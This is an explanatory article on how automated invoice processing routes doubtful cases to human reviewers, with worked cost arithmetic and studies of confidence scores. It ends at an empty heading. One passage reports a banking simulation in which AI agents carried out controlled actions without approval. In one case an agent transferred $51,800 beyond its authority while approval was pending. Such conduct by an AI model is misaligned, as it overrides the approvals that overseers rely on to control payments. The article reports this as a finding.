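# Human fallback in automated document processing, and learning from the exceptions

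## What happens to a document in a partly automated office?

Automated document processing is the use of software to read business documents, such as invoices, insurance claims and application forms, and enter the results in an organisation's records. Many offices automate only part of this work. A case that the software completes without anyone looking at it is a straight-through case. A case that it sends to a person is an exception, and the person who handles it is a reviewer. The reliability of the whole process depends on which cases reach a reviewer and what the reviewer does with them. Some offices also use reviewers' corrections to change the software, which can improve it or build a mistake into it.

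Supplier invoices make a good example, because an office can compare them with its own records of what it ordered and what arrived.

### One invoice, from mailbox to ledger

Suppose a furniture supplier emails an invoice for 40 chairs at $150 each. That makes $6,000, plus $480 in tax, so $6,480 in all.

At intake, software collects the attachment from a mailbox. Some documents go unprocessed by the software even at this stage. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that works inside the company's Business Central accounting software. The agent skips any email with more than ten attachments, does not process PDFs longer than ten pages, and leaves emails without a PDF for a person to handle.

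The next step is classification, which determines whether the document is an invoice and which supplier it came from. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a working system whose image classifier uses only the top 40 percent of the page, where logos and letterheads appear. It chose the correct supplier category out of 150 for 95.3 percent of 5,000 test documents. Another component splits batch files into single invoices.

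The software then reads the fields: supplier, invoice number, date, quantities, prices, tax and total. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, describes this step as largely solved by current models that take images as well as text, but says these models lack a dependable sign of when they are wrong. Systems therefore give each result a confidence score, meant to show how likely it is to be right, and send a case to a reviewer when the score falls below a threshold. Gosmar and Zenezini put typical thresholds at 80 to 90 percent, depending on the supplier, the field and how much risk the office accepts.

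After the invoice is read, the office checks the result. The simplest checks use only the page itself. For example, $6,000 plus $480 must equal $6,480, so a total misread as $6,840 fails. Other checks compare the invoice with the office's own records. The US Department of Defense defines a three-way match as a comparison of the obligating document, the receipt or acceptance, and the payment request. For the chairs, these are the purchase order, the goods receipt that the warehouse entered on delivery, and the invoice. In an example in Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a receiving worker records the arrival of five machines, and the accounts payable coordinator, who handles payments to suppliers, verifies that the invoice shows the same quantity.

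Offices usually tolerate small differences. At the University of Virginia, according to UVAFinance's *Match Exceptions FAQ* (2024), an invoice line becomes an exception if it exceeds the order line by 10 percent or by $100. If the purchase order listed the chairs at $140 each, the invoice would be $400 too high. That is only about 7 percent, but it is over the $100 limit, so the invoice would stay unpaid until somebody changed the order or corrected the invoice.

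Microsoft's agent also stops when it cannot identify the supplier. A supervisor can tell it to create a new supplier record. That record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because offices usually confirm a new supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department.

If nothing has stopped the invoice, the software posts it, which means entering it in the ledger as a debt to pay. Otherwise the invoice goes to a reviewer.

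Fallback and escalation are easy to confuse. Fallback is the route a case takes when the automated route is not used, which usually means a person handles it. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise. A clerk who types in a smudged invoice by hand is the fallback, and needs good eyesight but no special authority. The same clerk escalates by sending the $400 price difference to the buyer who negotiated the order. For software that acts on its own, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as routing the decision to a higher authority and resuming only when the answer arrives.

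Gosmar and Zenezini report that their system handled 926 of 955 documents, or 97 percent, without fallback. The other 29 went to an older text-recognition system or a manual web portal. The 97 percent is not a straight-through rate, because review by a person is part of their system and the 926 can include documents that a reviewer corrected.

### Why invoices stop

| Cause of the exception | Example | Would perfect reading remove it? |
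|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or unknown document | A ruined scan, or a brochure in the invoice mailbox | Only if the page is an invoice and its text survives |
| Low confidence | A total with a score below the threshold | Yes, if the scores reflected it |
| Failed check | Chairs ordered at $140 and billed at $150 | Only if a misreading caused the failure |
| Missing information | No order number, or no goods receipt yet | No, though better records would |
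| Judgement or authority | A new supplier, or a sum above the clerk's limit | No |

A correct invoice can still fail a check. One of the few public records of this work, *BPI Challenge 2019*, covers 251,734 order lines at a multinational paint company, handled by 607 human users and 20 automated ones. *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, by Porter, Masse and colleagues, tests whether completed cases followed the company's matching rules. Where the rules required the goods to arrive before the invoice, 93.8 percent of orders for goods complied, compared with 43.7 percent of orders for services. More than half of the completed service cases contained an amount that differed from the order, compared with 1.1 percent of all completed cases. These amounts were often close to multiples of the expected value. Porter and colleagues suspect that staff mixed up unit prices and totals,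 or that the software turned service records into receipts incorrectly, and reading invoices more accurately would not have fixed either problem.

When information is missing, it is often enough to wait. In the same company, some invoices could arrive before the goods, and the system blocked payment until the delivery was recorded.

Some exceptions raise questions of judgement or authority rather than reading. *TRACE* (2026) contains a worked example of a $45,000 invoice from an approved, low-risk supplier. The amount matches the purchase order exactly, and the software agent handling it treats the three-way match as satisfied. However, company policy now requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000. The agent is following an older written procedure with a higher limit, and procurement's approval is still pending. The agent has read the amounts correctly, and reading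 them better would not resolve the case, because the right answer depends on a decision that procurement has not yet made.

An office can shrink this category by writing its limits into rules and letting software approve everything beneath them. This delegates approval to the software without making it any better at reading documents. Somebody still has to choose the limit, answer for the payments made under it and, as the $45,000 invoice shows, keep the written version up to date. Some decisions that call for judgement also have to stay with people. Whether a consultant's half-finished report deserves full payment depends on what the client wanted and how much it values the relationship, and neither is on the invoice.

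### Ten thousand invoices

The rest of the arithmetic here uses one invented office that receives 10,000 invoices a month. The model reads 9,400 correctly and misreads 600. The system sends 1,500 to reviewers, including 450 of the misread ones.

| | Read correctly | Read wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 8,350 | 150 | 8,500 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 1,050 | 450 | 1,500 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

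Reviewers fix 360 of the 450 wrong invoices they receive and miss 90. Another 150 wrong invoices go straight through without review, so 240 errors remain at the end of the month. The 150 unreviewed errors are silent failures, meaning wrong results that the system doesn't flag and that enter the records as if they were right.

Coverage, the share of all cases that go straight through, is 85 percent. The straight-through error rate, the share of straight-through cases that are wrong, is 150 out of 8,500, or about 1.8 percent. Review has cut the overall error rate from 6 percent to 2.4 percent. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they see, but the office corrects only 60 percent of all errors, because 150 of them, a quarter of the total, never reach a reviewer and would remain even if reviewers caught everything they saw.

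Seven in ten exceptions, 1,050 in all, contain no reading error. Some are false alarms. Others are like the chairs, where the model read every figure correctly but a person still had to settle the price. The example counts only reading errors and generously assumes that reviewers never change a correct result to a wrong one. If they did so in one in a hundred of these 1,050 exceptions, about ten more errors would enter the books.

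### Published exception rates

Most published figures on whether 15 percent is a normal share of exceptions come from companies that sell the software or from research they pay for. *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026) reports an average exception rate of 19.9 percent and an average straight-through rate of 38.3 percent, from a survey of 194 finance and purchasing leaders. The previous edition of the survey, reported in Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), found an exception rate of 18.4 percent.

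The two rates for 2026 leave about 42 percent of invoices in neither group. People presumably approve or code many ordinary invoices without calling them exceptions. Under the definitions used here, every invoice outside the 38.3 percent would be an exception, so the exception rate would be nearly 62 percent.

Bottomline, a payments company, underwrote Bartolini's report. Ardent Partners' *The State of AP 2026 Pt. 1* (2026), a companion report from the same research firm and also based on 194 respondents, was sponsored by Medius and xSuite, which both sell invoice software. Ardent denies that Bottomline had any measurable influence on the content. That may well be true, but the averages still rest on what managers report about their own departments. Gosmar also works for a software vendor, as head of AI at Tesisquare. The paint company's log avoids this problem, but it mostly covers 2018,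 before language models entered the work.

### Software that acts

Earlier invoice robots followed fixed scripts. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) describes how one large company spent over a year and about $250,000 on outside help to automate a single invoice workflow. Afterwards, five people working with the robot could do what had previously taken twenty. The company still declined to extend the automation because set-up was so costly and the scripts were brittle.

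By late 2026 many offices are trying agents, programs built on language models that choose their own steps and operate other software. Vendors differ in how much they let agents do. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the company's agent drafts invoices but never posts one without human approval. The tasks it can handle are also changing quickly. Microsoft's overview lists purchase-order matching as unsupported, while *Automate the Gaps*, from the reseller Stoneridge Software, describes an agent that supports three-way matching. Some agents now work on exceptions. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one that resolves invoice exceptions on its own or suggests a resolution to the user, starting with missing receipts.

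Once software can act, its mistakes can include wrong payments as well as wrong numbers in a field. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four leading models simulated banking work. On nine tasks that he audited for approvals, 41 of the 255 attempts that carried out a controlled action did so without approval or for the wrong amount. None of the 41 were by Grok 4.7. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon read that its revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. Much like the agent with the $45,000 invoice, it had the right information but lacked permission. Agents also left required actions undone in 173 of the 574 attempts that reached the right main decision on the tasks without further instructions from a user.

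Late corrections also cause trouble. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen openly available models on a task that involved matching and posting invoices. Ten succeeded when all the information was there from the start, but six of those ten failed when a corrected goods receipt arrived partway through. Each model had one run per condition, so chance explains some of the change, and these were models small enough to run on local machines, not the strongest available. Models also performed inconsistently in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a July test of models that newer ones have since replaced. None scored above 2.6 percent on the measure that requires success in all eight attempts at an accounting task.

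Offices have traditionally guarded against bad payments by not letting the person who orders goods confirm delivery or release the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can put all of those controls under a single identity. Porter and colleagues found that some people at the paint company also performed more than one of the essential cross-checks, but an agent can do so on every invoice.

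In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, describes using fixed rules where the answer must always be the same, agents where documents need interpretation, and people for unusual cases. He also warns that a firm can raise its automation rate while its system approves bad loans or pays claims it should refuse. For example, if the invented office sent all 10,000 invoices straight through, its coverage would rise to 100 percent, but its errors would rise from 240 to 600.

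## How does the system tell that it may be wrong?

In the invented office, 450 of the 600 misread invoices reached a reviewer, although the system had no record of which invoices the model had misread. It relied on warning signals, which are measurements that tend to differ between right and wrong results. Some signals come from the page, some from the model, and some from comparing one reading with another.

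Researchers often grade such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect signal gets 1.

### Fixed checks

The simplest way to detect a possible error is to check rules that any correct invoice should satisfy, such as that net and tax add up to the total. Software can also compare the tax rate, 8 percent for the chairs, with a list of valid rates. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits that depend on all the other characters, so a single misread digit makes the number invalid. A valid IBAN may still belong to someone else, so offices also compare it with the one on file for the supplier.

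Fixed checks miss any wrong value that obeys the rules, such as a delivery date entered as the invoice date. Jin and colleagues included checksums and a check on the sum of net and tax in the confidence system they tested, but these rules added little. The errors in their documents were well formed, and none of the fields had a checksum. They expect the rules to help more with trade orders, which contain account and security numbers.

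### Probabilities inside the model

A classifier, such as the component that picks the supplier, gives each category a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With three known suppliers and raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If two suppliers had similar letterheads, the probability would be split between them, which is a useful warning. A document from a supplier that the classifier has never seen may produce no warning, because the probabilities must still add up to 1 across the three known suppliers, and one of them can get nearly everything just by being the least bad match.

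A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a few digits, and calculates a probability for each. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) combine these probabilities into one score using the geometric mean, which is the *m*-th root of the product of the *m* probabilities. For tokens at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the geometric mean is 0.73, while the ordinary average is 0.79. The one low-probability token lowers the geometric mean more, which is desirable when a single wrong digit makes the whole value wrong.

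Token probabilities can show when a model is uncertain between two readings, such as $6,480 and $6,840, but they miss errors that arise before the model starts writing. Kumar (2026) explains in *Beyond Logprobs* that a model can copy the noise in a bad scan with high probability on every token. Kumar tested this with GPT-4o on fields from DocILE, a public collection of real business invoices. The average token probability reached an AUROC of only 0.705. A classifier trained on fuller token statistics, such as the lowest token probability and the spread, reached 0.880, and one trained on how well text-recognition software could read the page reached 0.896. Kumar concludes that documents rather than models cause the errors. The 0.016 gap between the two classifiers, on 267 test fields, is too small to establish that, but it does show that page quality is worth measuring.

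Some offices cannot use token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026) had to leave them out for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, because neither model provided them at the time.

### Asking for a confidence figure

A system can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the scores tend to cluster near the top. In one case from Jin and colleagues, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite mistook an invoice's print time for its issue date and gave an average confidence of 0.94. Jin and colleagues also calculated that an office relying on stated confidence could accept between 0.1 and 7.0 percent of fields, depending on the model and the documents, while keeping errors among the accepted fields to 10 percent or less.

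Separate requests to a checking model do better. Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, makes five such requests with different instructions. Some ask for a score for the whole output, some for a score for every field, and some for a list of suspicious fields before an overall score. On all four of their datasets, the averaged scores separated right outputs from wrong ones better than token probabilities or a single checking request did. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which sells tools of this kind, but they have published the code and the test data.

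### Agreement between readings

The system can also run the extraction several times and count how often the answers match. If the model reads the total as $6,480 three times and $6,840 twice, the score is 0.6. This catches errors that vary by chance but misses any that the model repeats every time, and Jin and colleagues found many of those in invoices and order forms. The score is also coarse, since five runs can produce only a handful of different values.

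Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how misleading it can be when a model repeats the same answer. Students in a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, using hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Invoices are far easier than graduate science and newer models have replaced GPT-4.1, so the 48 percent figure does not apply to an accounts department.

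Using a different model for the second reading removes some repeated errors, but models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model at 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

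Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem for invoices, because they offer only a few wrong answers. Two models that misread $6,480 at random would rarely produce the same wrong total. They are more likely to make the same mistake when the page is misleading, for example when last month's balance is printed in large type next to this month's. In Jin and colleagues' tests on real invoices, adding a second model raised the share of fields that an office could accept at a 10 percent error limit from about 40 to 49 percent, partly because the system could choose the more plausible value when the two models disagreed.

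Kumar gets two readings of a page from one model by prompting it in two ways. The model tends to invent values for fields that are not on the page when asked for each field by name, and to miss inconspicuous fields when asked what the page contains. Because the two prompts lead to different errors, a mismatch between the readings is a sign that a value may be wrong. Adding the second reading raised the AUROC of Kumar's combined score from 0.911 to 0.928.

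### Unfamiliar documents

All these signals work best on documents like those the office has seen before, so some systems also test for familiarity. Jin and colleagues divide the page into a 32-by-32 grid, mark every cell that contains text, and look for earlier documents with a similar pattern. They then check whether the value is in the same place as that field was on those documents. The number of useful matches was the most influential signal in their combined score. The test covers only layout, not what the text says, so an invoice with the supplier's usual layout but a new bank account looks familiar.

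*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without such a test. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and a smaller model then located each one on the page. A scoring program combined the smaller model's internal activity with a check of the text at that location. The score's AUROC was 0.940 on familiar kinds of document, but fell to 0.783 on registration forms for foreign agents and 0.611 on notices of large shareholdings. On the shareholding notices, 81.9 percent of values that scored 0.90 or more were right, compared with 77.2 percent of all values, so a high score added little evidence that a value was right. Scores for values from Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker extractor, also became less reliable on both kinds of form.

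The remedy may need little labelled data. Harikrishnan and colleagues also scored whether the system had found the right place on the page. After further training on about 120 labelled fields from the new forms, the AUROC of that location score rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholding notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registration forms. They report no similar improvement in the scores for the extracted values, which matter more to an office that makes payments based on those values.

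### Measured performance

| Signal | Study | Extraction model | Documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Kumar | GPT-4o | Real invoices | 0.705 |
| Stated confidence | Kumar | GPT-4o | Real invoices | 0.692 |
| Stated confidence | Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Invoices, order forms | 0.55–0.74 |
| Agreement of five runs | Kumar | GPT-4o | Real invoices | 0.744 |
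| Agreement of five runs | Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Invoices, order forms | 0.54–0.73 |
| Combined | Kumar | GPT-4o | Real invoices | 0.928 |
| Combined | Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Invoices, order forms | 0.91–0.997 |
| Combined | Harikrishnan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Familiar types | 0.940 |
| Combined | Harikrishnan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Unfamiliar forms | 0.611, 0.783 |

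Three separate teams found that the combined scores are much better than any single simple signal on familiar documents. The highest figures come from clean, artificially generated invoices. On real invoices, Jin and colleagues' combined score reached about 0.91.

One of Kumar's main results cannot be right as stated. The paper reports 99.1 percent accuracy on the most confident 80 percent of fields, in a test where 73.3 percent of all fields were correct. Even if every correct field ranked above every incorrect one, accuracy on that 80 percent would be only 73.3 divided by 80, or about 92 percent. The abstract attributes the 99.1 percent to "the top confidence band", which is possible if that band is narrow enough.

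Errors in the answer keys make all such measurements less accurate. Goh and Mueller found substantial mistakes in every public extraction benchmark they reviewed, including an examination date labelled as a date of birth. If a key is wrong, a signal that rates the correct value as reliable is counted as incorrect.

### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An office that wants to know how many errors to expect also needs calibrated scores, meaning scores that match actual accuracy. For example, about 90 percent of the results that score 0.9 should be right.

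To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the hypothetical office uses only the score to decide which invoices go to reviewers, and sorts a month's 10,000 invoices into three bands.

| Band | Invoices | Average score | Read correctly | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (straight through) | 8,500 | 0.99 | 8,350 | 98.2% | 0.8 points |
| Middle (to a reviewer) | 1,000 | 0.90 | 800 | 80% | 10 points |
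| Low (to a reviewer) | 500 | 0.70 | 250 | 50% | 20 points |

The scores put the bands in the right order, but they are all too high. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighting each band by its share of the invoices. Here it is 0.0265, which looks excellent because the high band holds 85 percent of the invoices. The average hides the larger error in the low band, where a score of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of about 50 percent.

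This is fairly easy to fix if the office has enough checked cases. It can replace 0.70 with 0.50 and 0.90 with 0.80, which keeps the scores in the same order. When Kumar applied a more refined version of this correction, the calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034, while the AUROC fell only from 0.928 to 0.926.

A correction based on all invoices together can still leave the scores for one supplier badly wrong. Suppose 100 of the 8,500 invoices in the high band come from a supplier whose layout is hard for the model to read, and it misreads 40 of them. It misreads 110 of the other 8,400, so 98.7 percent of those are right. Accuracy for the whole band is still 98.2 percent, which gives no sign that a score of 0.99 on this supplier's invoices corresponds to an accuracy of only 60 percent.

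Shrestha and Kim found the same pattern in medical documents. GPT-4.1 extracted drug names, conditions and similar items from 1,000 drug labels, with an overall calibration error of 0.018 across 110,664 items. In the section on use in children, which supplied fewer than 2,000 of the items, the error was 0.214, and only 74.3 percent of the items were correct. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged correctness, so some of those judgments may be wrong. The direction of the error also varied. GPT-4.1's confidence scores were too low for most sections of the drug labels and too high for radiology reports, where physicians had supplied the correct answers. On invoices, Kumar found good calibration for numbers and overconfidence for free text such as descriptions.

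An office therefore has to check calibration separately by supplier, field and document type. This is difficult for small groups. A supplier that sends five invoices a month provides 60 cases a year, and three or four errors among them could easily be due to chance.

### From fields to whole documents

A score for each field lets a reviewer go straight to the doubtful one, but payment depends on the whole invoice. If an invoice has 20 fields, each has a 99 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so nearly one invoice in five would contain an error. Under the same assumptions, reading 94 percent of invoices without error, as the invented office does, requires about 99.7 percent accuracy on each field.

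Errors are seldom independent, since one coffee stain can ruin six fields. The share of fully correct invoices would be 99 percent if every error fell on the same few invoices, and 80 percent if no two errors shared an invoice. In Goh and Mueller's data, errors bunch somewhat. In a test that asked for 56 kinds of personal information, GPT-5 filled in 97.9 percent of fields correctly and got 46.0 percent of documents completely right, compared with the roughly 30 percent expected if errors were independent.

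An ordinary average is a poor way to turn field scores into a document score. With 19 fields at 0.99 and one at 0.10, it is 0.95, even though one field probably needs correcting. Goh and Mueller include a harmonic average (the number of fields divided by the sum of 1 over each score), which gives about 0.69. Harikrishnan and colleagues suggest accepting a document only if every field it depends on meets its own threshold, though they did not test this. For an invoice, those fields would include the bank account and the total, but perhaps not the supplier's fax number.

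### Fallback options that models fail to choose

A system can also give the model a fallback option, such as an "Other" category for anything that fits none of the named ones. This helps only if the model chooses it when the instructions require it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do so in *Lost in the Fallback*, using small models that choose from a fixed list and return a probability for each option.

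Suppose an office sorts invoices into fifteen named queues plus Other, and then closes the queue for legal fees. The model still has to recognise a lawyer's bill, but must now put it under Other.

Xie and colleagues tested that change with short texts: requests to digital assistants, questions to banks, and general knowledge questions. They wrote four prompts for each text, each with a full list of categories and sixteen options, one of them the fallback. The text's true category had its own option in two prompts and fell under the fallback in the other two. Each pair described the fallback in two equivalent ways, once by listing the categories it covered and once as everything without its own option. A reliable model should change its choice when the true category loses its own option, but not when only the wording changes.

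The test covered four open models, each with about 4 billion parameters, and three datasets. Depending on the model and dataset, the models answered all four requests correctly for 18.2 to 81.0 percent of texts. The clearest failure was by Intern-Decision on the general knowledge questions. Xie and colleagues used the 329 questions that it had classified correctly in a separate test. With the fallback described as "everything else", it chose correctly for 97.9 percent of them when the right category had its own option, but for 23.1 percent when the fallback was the right choice.

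Difficulty in recognising the category cannot explain all of this. When the researchers supplied the correct category along with the question, a model called JevK5 made no mistakes on the named options. It still chose the fallback in only 71.1 percent of the cases that required it under one wording, and 14.8 percent under the other. The models also did badly when they could defer to a stronger model. They were given estimates of quality and cost and a rule for weighing them, but none of the four chose correctly on the same question both when the rule called for deferring and when it did not. Two of them never deferred. Doing the arithmetic in advance fixed the problem for two models, including one that had never deferred.

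A better design lets the model name the category and leaves the routing to ordinary code. For Intern-Decision on the general knowledge questions, this raised the share of texts handled correctly in both cases, with and without a named option, from 21.0 to 65.8 percent. The remaining errors came from misclassification, which still sent 22.8 percent of texts to the fallback when they had their own option.

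The tests used small models and short texts, and the strongest current models may follow such rules far better. The results also varied a good deal, and the 81.0 percent came from the model Kev on the banking questions. An office can easily run the same test by removing a category from its own list and checking whether documents from that category go to Other.

### Referral to a stronger model

Before an office pays a person to look at a doubtful case, it can try a more capable model. This is escalation from one piece of software to another. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for when it pays. Let *b* be the chance that the small model's answer is right, *q* the chance that the stronger model would be right, *c* the cost of using it, and *L* the cost of an error. Keeping the answer costs (1 − *b*)*L* on average, and referring it costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Referral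 is therefore cheaper when

*b* < *q* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose an undetected invoice error costs $20, and the stronger model costs 20 cents and is right 97 percent of the time. The small model should then keep only the cases it is at least 96 percent likely to get right. Shaikh also allows the small model to refer a case partway through an answer, which saves the cost of finishing it and so raises the threshold slightly.

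Poorly calibrated estimates of *b* limit how well the rule can work. Shaikh proves that, at this threshold, bad estimates cost at most *L* times the average gap between the estimated and true chances. With $20 at stake and an average gap of 0.05, that is up to $1 per invoice, five times the price of the stronger model. The worst cases are confident errors, which the small model never refers. In Shaikh's simulation, disguising 30 percent of the small model's failures as likely successes cut accuracy from 95.2 to 85.7 percent. The system also referred 37 percent of cases instead of 47, although it needed to refer more.

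Shaikh then tried a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3 percent alone, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 80.9 percent. The combined system solved 74.7 percent by referring 37 percent of tasks to the larger model, on average less than a third of the way through the small model's answer. Together the two models produced about as much text as the small one would have alone, but the total cost would still rise because the larger model's text is more expensive to produce.

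The larger model also has to be better at the task. On Ding's science questions, sending low-agreement cases to larger models produced at most 36 percent correct answers. The mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini got 40 percent right when it answered every question itself, and the full GPT-4.1 got only 33 percent.

Even a better model cannot handle every case. Of the 97 programming tasks that Shaikh's small model failed, the larger one also failed 43. With invoices, the cases that both models fail would include ruined scans and missing goods receipts, where somebody has to call the supplier or the warehouse.

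## Where should the line between machine and reviewer be drawn?

An invoice with a missing goods receipt goes to a person whatever the confidence score, because no model can supply the receipt. When a reading is doubtful, the office can accept the machine's value or pay somebody to check it. By setting a confidence threshold, the office makes that choice for thousands of invoices at once, and the best threshold depends on what reviews and errors cost.

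### The cost rule

The problem dates from the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and asked when such a machine should decline to name one. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for declining, which researchers call the reject option. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the rule to three costs: *w*<sub>c</sub> for a right answer, *w*<sub>e</sub> for a wrong one and *w*<sub>r</sub> for declining. The machine should decline when its chance of being wrong is more than

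(*w*<sub>r</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>) / (*w*<sub>e</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>).

In an office, declining means sending the case to a reviewer, who costs money and also makes mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is right, *h* the chance that the reviewer would be right, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. Shaikh's rule for calling a stronger model applies here too, with a person in place of the model. Review is cheaper when

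*p* < *h* − *c*/*L*.

This is Chow's rule with *w*<sub>c</sub> = 0, *w*<sub>e</sub> = *L* and *w*<sub>r</sub> = *c* + (1 − *h*)*L*. It has the same form as Shaikh's rule for calling a stronger model, with a person in place of the stronger model.

Suppose an invoice error costs $40, a review costs $2 and the reviewer is right 97 percent of the time. The threshold for accepting the machine's reading is then 0.97 − 2/40, or 0.92. If the reviewer is right only 90 percent of the time, the threshold drops to 0.85, so the less accurate reviewer should receive fewer cases. If the machine has an 88 percent chance of reading an invoice correctly, the average cost is $4.80 for accepting the reading, $3.20 for sending it to the better reviewer and $6 for sending it to the weaker one.

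The confidence scores mainly need to be accurate around the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the machine should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.8. Whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't change the decision. But if the machine gives an invoice a score of 0.99 when its real chance of being right is 60 percent, it will answer when it should have sent the invoice to a reviewer, so the rule needs calibrated scores.

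The values of *c* and *L* have to come from outside the formula. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) leaves it to the user to weigh the inconvenience of a rejected case against the consequences of an error. For invoices, the loss varies widely. With the better reviewer, the threshold is 0.965 if an error costs $400 and 0.87 if it costs $20. A single threshold for every supplier and field therefore wastes reviews on cases where an error would cost little and lets expensive errors through.

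A fixed *h* suits a reviewer who reads the invoice from scratch, but many reviewers instead check a value that the machine has already filled in. In the invented office, reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the results they check and never spoil a correct one. A review then saves 0.8(1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it is worth doing when *p* is below 1 − *c*/(0.8*L*), or about 0.94. If reviewers also spoiled one correct result in a hundred, the threshold would fall to about 0.93.

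### Errors against coverage

The table applies these costs to the invented office's three score bands and assumes that reviewers catch 80 percent of errors in each. The benefit of review shrinks quickly across the bands.

| Invoices reviewed | Coverage | Errors left | Errors fixed per 100 added reviews | Total cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 600 | – | $24,000 |
| Low band (500) | 95% | 400 | 40 | $17,000 |
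| Low and middle bands (1,500) | 85% | 240 | 16 | $12,600 |
| All (10,000) | 0% | 120 | 1.4 | $24,800 |

Reviewing everything leaves the fewest errors but costs slightly more than reviewing nothing. The last 8,500 reviews cost $17,000 and fix 120 errors, which is about $142 to fix an error that would have cost $40.

A graph of errors against coverage is a standard way to compare thresholds. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's result that the slope at any point equals the rejection threshold, expressed as a chance of error. At a threshold of 20 percent, the next cases to be rejected each have about a 20 percent chance of being wrong, so rejecting 100 of them removes about 20 errors from the accepted pile. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors would correct about 16 of those, as in the middle band. Because the least certain cases are rejected first, each further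 rejection removes fewer errors than the one before.

This assumes that higher scores mean better results. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising a threshold can never lower the accuracy of the accepted cases if and only if the cases in any band of scores the office cuts off are no more accurate on average than the cases above it. In the proof, the accuracy before the cut is an average over the removed band and the remaining cases, so removing the band improves accuracy only if the band is less accurate than the rest.

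The supplier with the difficult layout can break this condition. Its 100 invoices all score about 0.99, but the machine misreads 40 of them. Suppose the office raises its threshold to accept only the 1,000 highest-scoring invoices, which include these 100. At the usual error rate, the other 900 contain about 12 errors, so the error rate of the accepted pile rises from 1.8 percent to about 5.2 percent.

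A separate threshold for that supplier would help. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. Sending all 100 of the supplier's invoices to reviewers would cost $200 and fix about 32 errors, worth $1,280.

Doku also tested what happens as conditions change, using film ratings, online shopping and hospital records. On film ratings split by date, a confidence signal based on how many ratings the system had seen broke the condition three times, as often as random selection did. Signals that took account of recent behaviour or of disagreement between models broke it once or twice. Doku also tried the common alternative of training a classifier on the system's past errors to recognise "exceptional" cases. Its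 AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on new data. None of these tests used invoices, but invoice processing could have a similar problem. When a supplier has just redesigned its form, the number of its old invoices the system has processed is a poor reason to trust how it reads the new ones.

### Testing a threshold on new cases

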